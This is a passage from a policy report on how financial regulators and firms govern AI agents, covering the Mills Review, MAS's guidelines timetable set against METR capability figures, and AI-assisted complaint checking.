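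Tan (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* that Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why an agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. Even equal limits may be too loose. If a manager may trade up to $1 million at a time, a mistake puts up to $1 million at risk. Fifty agents running on the same model could all make the same mistake within minutes and put $50 million at risk, so the firm also needs a limit on their combined trades.

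### What delegation does to accountability

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which drew on 140 written submissions, describes five roles for a person working with AI. At first the person uses AI as a tool, then plans and acts together with it, then chooses among its recommendations. Later the person only authorises actions that AI has prepared. Finally, AI acts continuously within set limits while the person monitors the results.

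Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation. A bank that already approves loans automatically doesn't change anyone's role by using a better model for that step. But if it lets AI decide which documents to request, negotiate the terms and pay out the loan, staff move from doing those tasks to monitoring them.

Mills found that Britain's rules on senior managers and on good outcomes for customers work well while people still make the decisions. The table shows where Mills expects problems as people delegate more of them to AI.

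| Area of regulation | AI prepares actions and a person authorises them | AI acts and a person monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' accountability | Harder to oversee the process | Hard to prove that anyone had meaningful control |
| Good outcomes for customers | Harder to show that customers understood and consented | One-off consent may not be enough |
| Keeping services running | One failure may disrupt several firms | Failures may spread rapidly across markets |
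| Financial advice | Recommendations may resemble regulated advice | AI may manage people's money outside the rules on advice |
| Which companies need authorisation | Unauthorised companies may influence financial decisions | The rules may miss the companies with the most influence |

Problems arise earlier in the last two areas, as soon as AI gives personal recommendations. In the review's research, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

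Reviewing one firm at a time would miss some of these risks. British savers keep about £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest, according to Mills. If agents moved a tenth of it to better accounts over one weekend, exactly as their customers wanted, £30 billion would leave the banks that relied on it, even if each bank's own AI worked perfectly. The thematic reviews in Australia and Singapore could not have detected such a problem, because they examined how each firm controlled its own AI.

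Mills does not predict that finance will become fully autonomous, and the review contains few findings about whether particular firms' controls worked. Many of the submissions also came from firms with an interest in how the FCA regulates them. The review is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for judging their extent.

### Which failures money and effort can fix

Firms could fix some of the failures in this report with a larger budget and a determined manager, but others come from qualities that increase as AI becomes more capable.

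| Failure | What money and effort can do | What stronger AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records | Search for missing uses and name an owner for each | There are more uses, and some agents exist for only minutes |
| Missing documents | Write them and check that staff follow them | AI can draft much of the paperwork |
| Lack of skills | Train staff and hire specialists | Knowledge goes out of date sooner |
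| Opacity | Use a simpler model if one can do the job | For many tasks, no simpler model can |
| Volume | Add reviewers and automatic checks | Output grows faster than the number of reviewers |
| Speed | Set limits and automatic stops in advance | Harm can occur before a person reacts |
| Autonomy | Restrict what the AI can do | Restrictions remove more of the benefit |

The lender with the black-box credit model solved its problem by switching to a simpler model, which worked because simple models can predict defaults reasonably well. But a simple model can't read a 200-page medical report and answer questions about it, so an insurer that wants AI to do this has to accept a model it can't fully explain or keep the work with people. This choice seems to be becoming more common. Neural networks and generative AI, which are generally harder to explain, made up 32% of the use cases in development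 on ASIC's list.

The problem with autonomy is partly commercial, because each human approval reduces the time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes an employee 20 minutes. An agent that needs four approvals of three minutes each saves eight minutes. With one approval it saves 17, and with none it saves all 20. As agents make fewer visible mistakes, managers will find it harder to justify the approvals, even if the remaining mistakes are serious.

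A firm can pay to test a second supplier's model today. But some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected switching suppliers to become more difficult as firms build models into agents throughout their core business. A firm that switched would then have to retest whole processes instead of one tool.

Fixing the simpler failures still matters because the other controls depend on it. A firm can't restrict an agent it hasn't recorded, and an automatic stop is of little use if nobody knows what to do after it triggers. The present failures are therefore a good guide to which firms will be unprepared, but they are less useful for judging the harm that stronger AI could do at a firm with good records and skilled staff.

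### Whether the gap will widen

ASIC thought it likely that any gap between firms' use of AI and their governance of it would widen as they adopted more AI. The case for this is strong because a team can switch on a new AI feature in a day, but changing a contract, validating a model and hiring specialists take months. Firms also record the savings within a year, but the harm may take years to come to light.

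Competition adds to the pressure. The lagging lender in ASIC's review planned to expand despite its black-box model because it feared falling behind. Even APRA warned that firms that fail to embrace AI may be at a strategic disadvantage, so a chief executive could reasonably conclude that delay is risky too.

But a firm can prevent the gap by requiring someone to validate each use of AI before it goes live. Faster development then creates a queue of projects instead of a set of unchecked models. ASIC thought the four firms whose governance was ahead of their AI use had deliberately chosen to go slowly. The eight heavier users with mature governance had kept up so far, though ASIC warned they could come under pressure.

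The gap between AI use and oversight will probably widen at firms that let teams launch first and document later, as many of the firms APRA studied seem to do. Firms that hold back launches until the documentation is done will adopt AI more slowly. They will forgo larger benefits as AI becomes more useful, so their boards will face more requests to allow earlier launches.

### Whether existing rules can adapt

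Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables supported the PRA's existing approach, and several called its principles on model risk pragmatic. Mills also concluded that the overall framework is still sound, and found that firms wanted clarity about how it applies rather than a new one. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the rules on senior managers and good customer outcomes will stay as they are, although the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

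The best argument for general duties is that they apply to new technology immediately. A British bank that launches a new kind of AI agent tomorrow already owes its customers good outcomes, and a named executive is already accountable.

The roundtables also exposed the weakness of this approach. Some of the same participants doubted that traditional validation could still work as agents spread, and said agents also challenged the idea of a human in the loop. If they are right, firms will keep the same duties but lose two of the main methods for meeting them.

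Firms could instead test and monitor the results of whole AI systems, but a general duty leaves each firm to decide how much testing is enough. Few of the firms that APRA studied had turned its general standards into working controls. Existing rules can probably adapt to stronger AI if supervisors give worked examples and check what firms do with them.

### Whether regulators are too slow

In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait and see" approach to AI. The criticism gets stronger as AI spreads, because thousands of customers may be harmed at once before a supervisor that waits for evidence acts. By the time an investigation ends, firms may also have replaced the system that caused the harm.

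The authorities have since designated critical suppliers, but none of them is mainly an AI developer. The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice nine months after the committee's report.

Singapore shows that even an active supervisor can take more than two years to move from reviewing banks to issuing final guidelines. MAS reviewed its banks in mid-2024 and opened a consultation on guidelines in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*. It issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Rahmat Lim reported that MAS had first proposed a 12-month transition period, but the final timetable gives firms two years to meet the expectations on controls over the AI life cycle.

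The life-cycle controls in the draft, which come last, included human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. More capable AI is likely to strain these controls most.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how quickly their abilities grow. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The table shows METR's figures alongside the Singapore timetable. Mills cites the first and third figures from METR, and the others come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026).

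| Period | What MAS did or plans | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | Prepared and began its review of banks | About 4 minutes (March) |
| Early 2025 | Had just published the results | About 1 hour (March) |
| Early 2026 | Closed its consultation | About 12 hours (February) |
| Late 2026 | Issued the guidelines | Up to 27 hours (November) |
| October 2027 | Oversight and risk management expectations apply | Unknown |
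| October 2028 | Life-cycle expectations apply | Unknown |

The last figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so the increases between the figures are approximate. METR put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace continued for the two years between the issue of the guidelines and their final stage, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold. At the longer-run doubling time of seven months that Mills cites, it would grow about 11-fold. The gap between these estimates shows how little MAS could know in 2026 about the AI its guidelines will govern in 2028.

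These figures mainly measure performance on software tasks, where a program can often check the results in seconds. Checking whether an insurer treated a bereaved customer fairly takes longer. A bank also couldn't use an agent that handled only half of its mortgage applications correctly. AI's usefulness in finance may therefore grow much more slowly than its time horizon.

The measure is still relevant to oversight because it indicates how much work AI could do between human checks. If an agent completes the equivalent of 27 hours' work before anyone reviews that work, a mistake in the first hour can affect everything that follows.

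Singapore's firms have guidance despite the slow timetable, and they can start work before the deadlines. An industry handbook appeared in March 2026, seven months before the guidelines. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce in July on the security risks of frontier AI. Before the guidelines came out, Fintech News Singapore noted that they would cover agents alongside other uses of AI.

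Writing rules quickly also has drawbacks. If MAS had written detailed rules right after its 2024 review, the rules might have focused on chatbots that helped staff, which was how banks mostly used generative AI then. But long before supervisors finish writing guidance, they can ask firms for an AI agent's access list or shutdown test.

### Using AI to strengthen oversight

More capable AI could also improve oversight. Mills suggests that AI could help all three lines of defence and let firms monitor their activities continuously instead of relying on samples and periodic reviews.

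Suppose a bank sends 50,000 replies to complaints in a year and 50 contain a serious error. Staff who read a random 500 would find 0.5 errors on average and have about a 61% chance of finding none. Now suppose an AI checker reads every reply and flags 80% of those with errors and 1% of the good ones. It would flag about 540 replies, including 40 with errors. By reading the flagged replies instead of the random sample, staff would find 80 times as many errors while reading slightly more replies.

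The result depends on the checker making different mistakes from the AI that wrote the replies. If both run on the same model, they may misread the same clause in a policy. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from misreadings they share. The checker would miss all 30 and find only 16 of the other 20, leaving 34 faulty replies instead of 10. The bank could reduce this risk by using a checker from a different developer.

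AI can also find more problems than people can fix, as the firms in the FCA's review discovered. A bank that finds 40 faulty replies has to correct them, look for their cause and compensate customers where necessary. If it budgets only for the checking, it will have a better record of its errors without fixing them.

Mills proposes that the FCA itself use AI to watch for patterns across firms, such as several lenders suddenly refusing the same kind of customer. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. The monitoring could reveal shared faults that no single firm can see, but it would require timely data in a consistent format. A firm that doesn't know which model made a decision could not supply that data. The FCA would also need enough staff to follow up the warnings, or it would face the same backlog as the firms it supervises.
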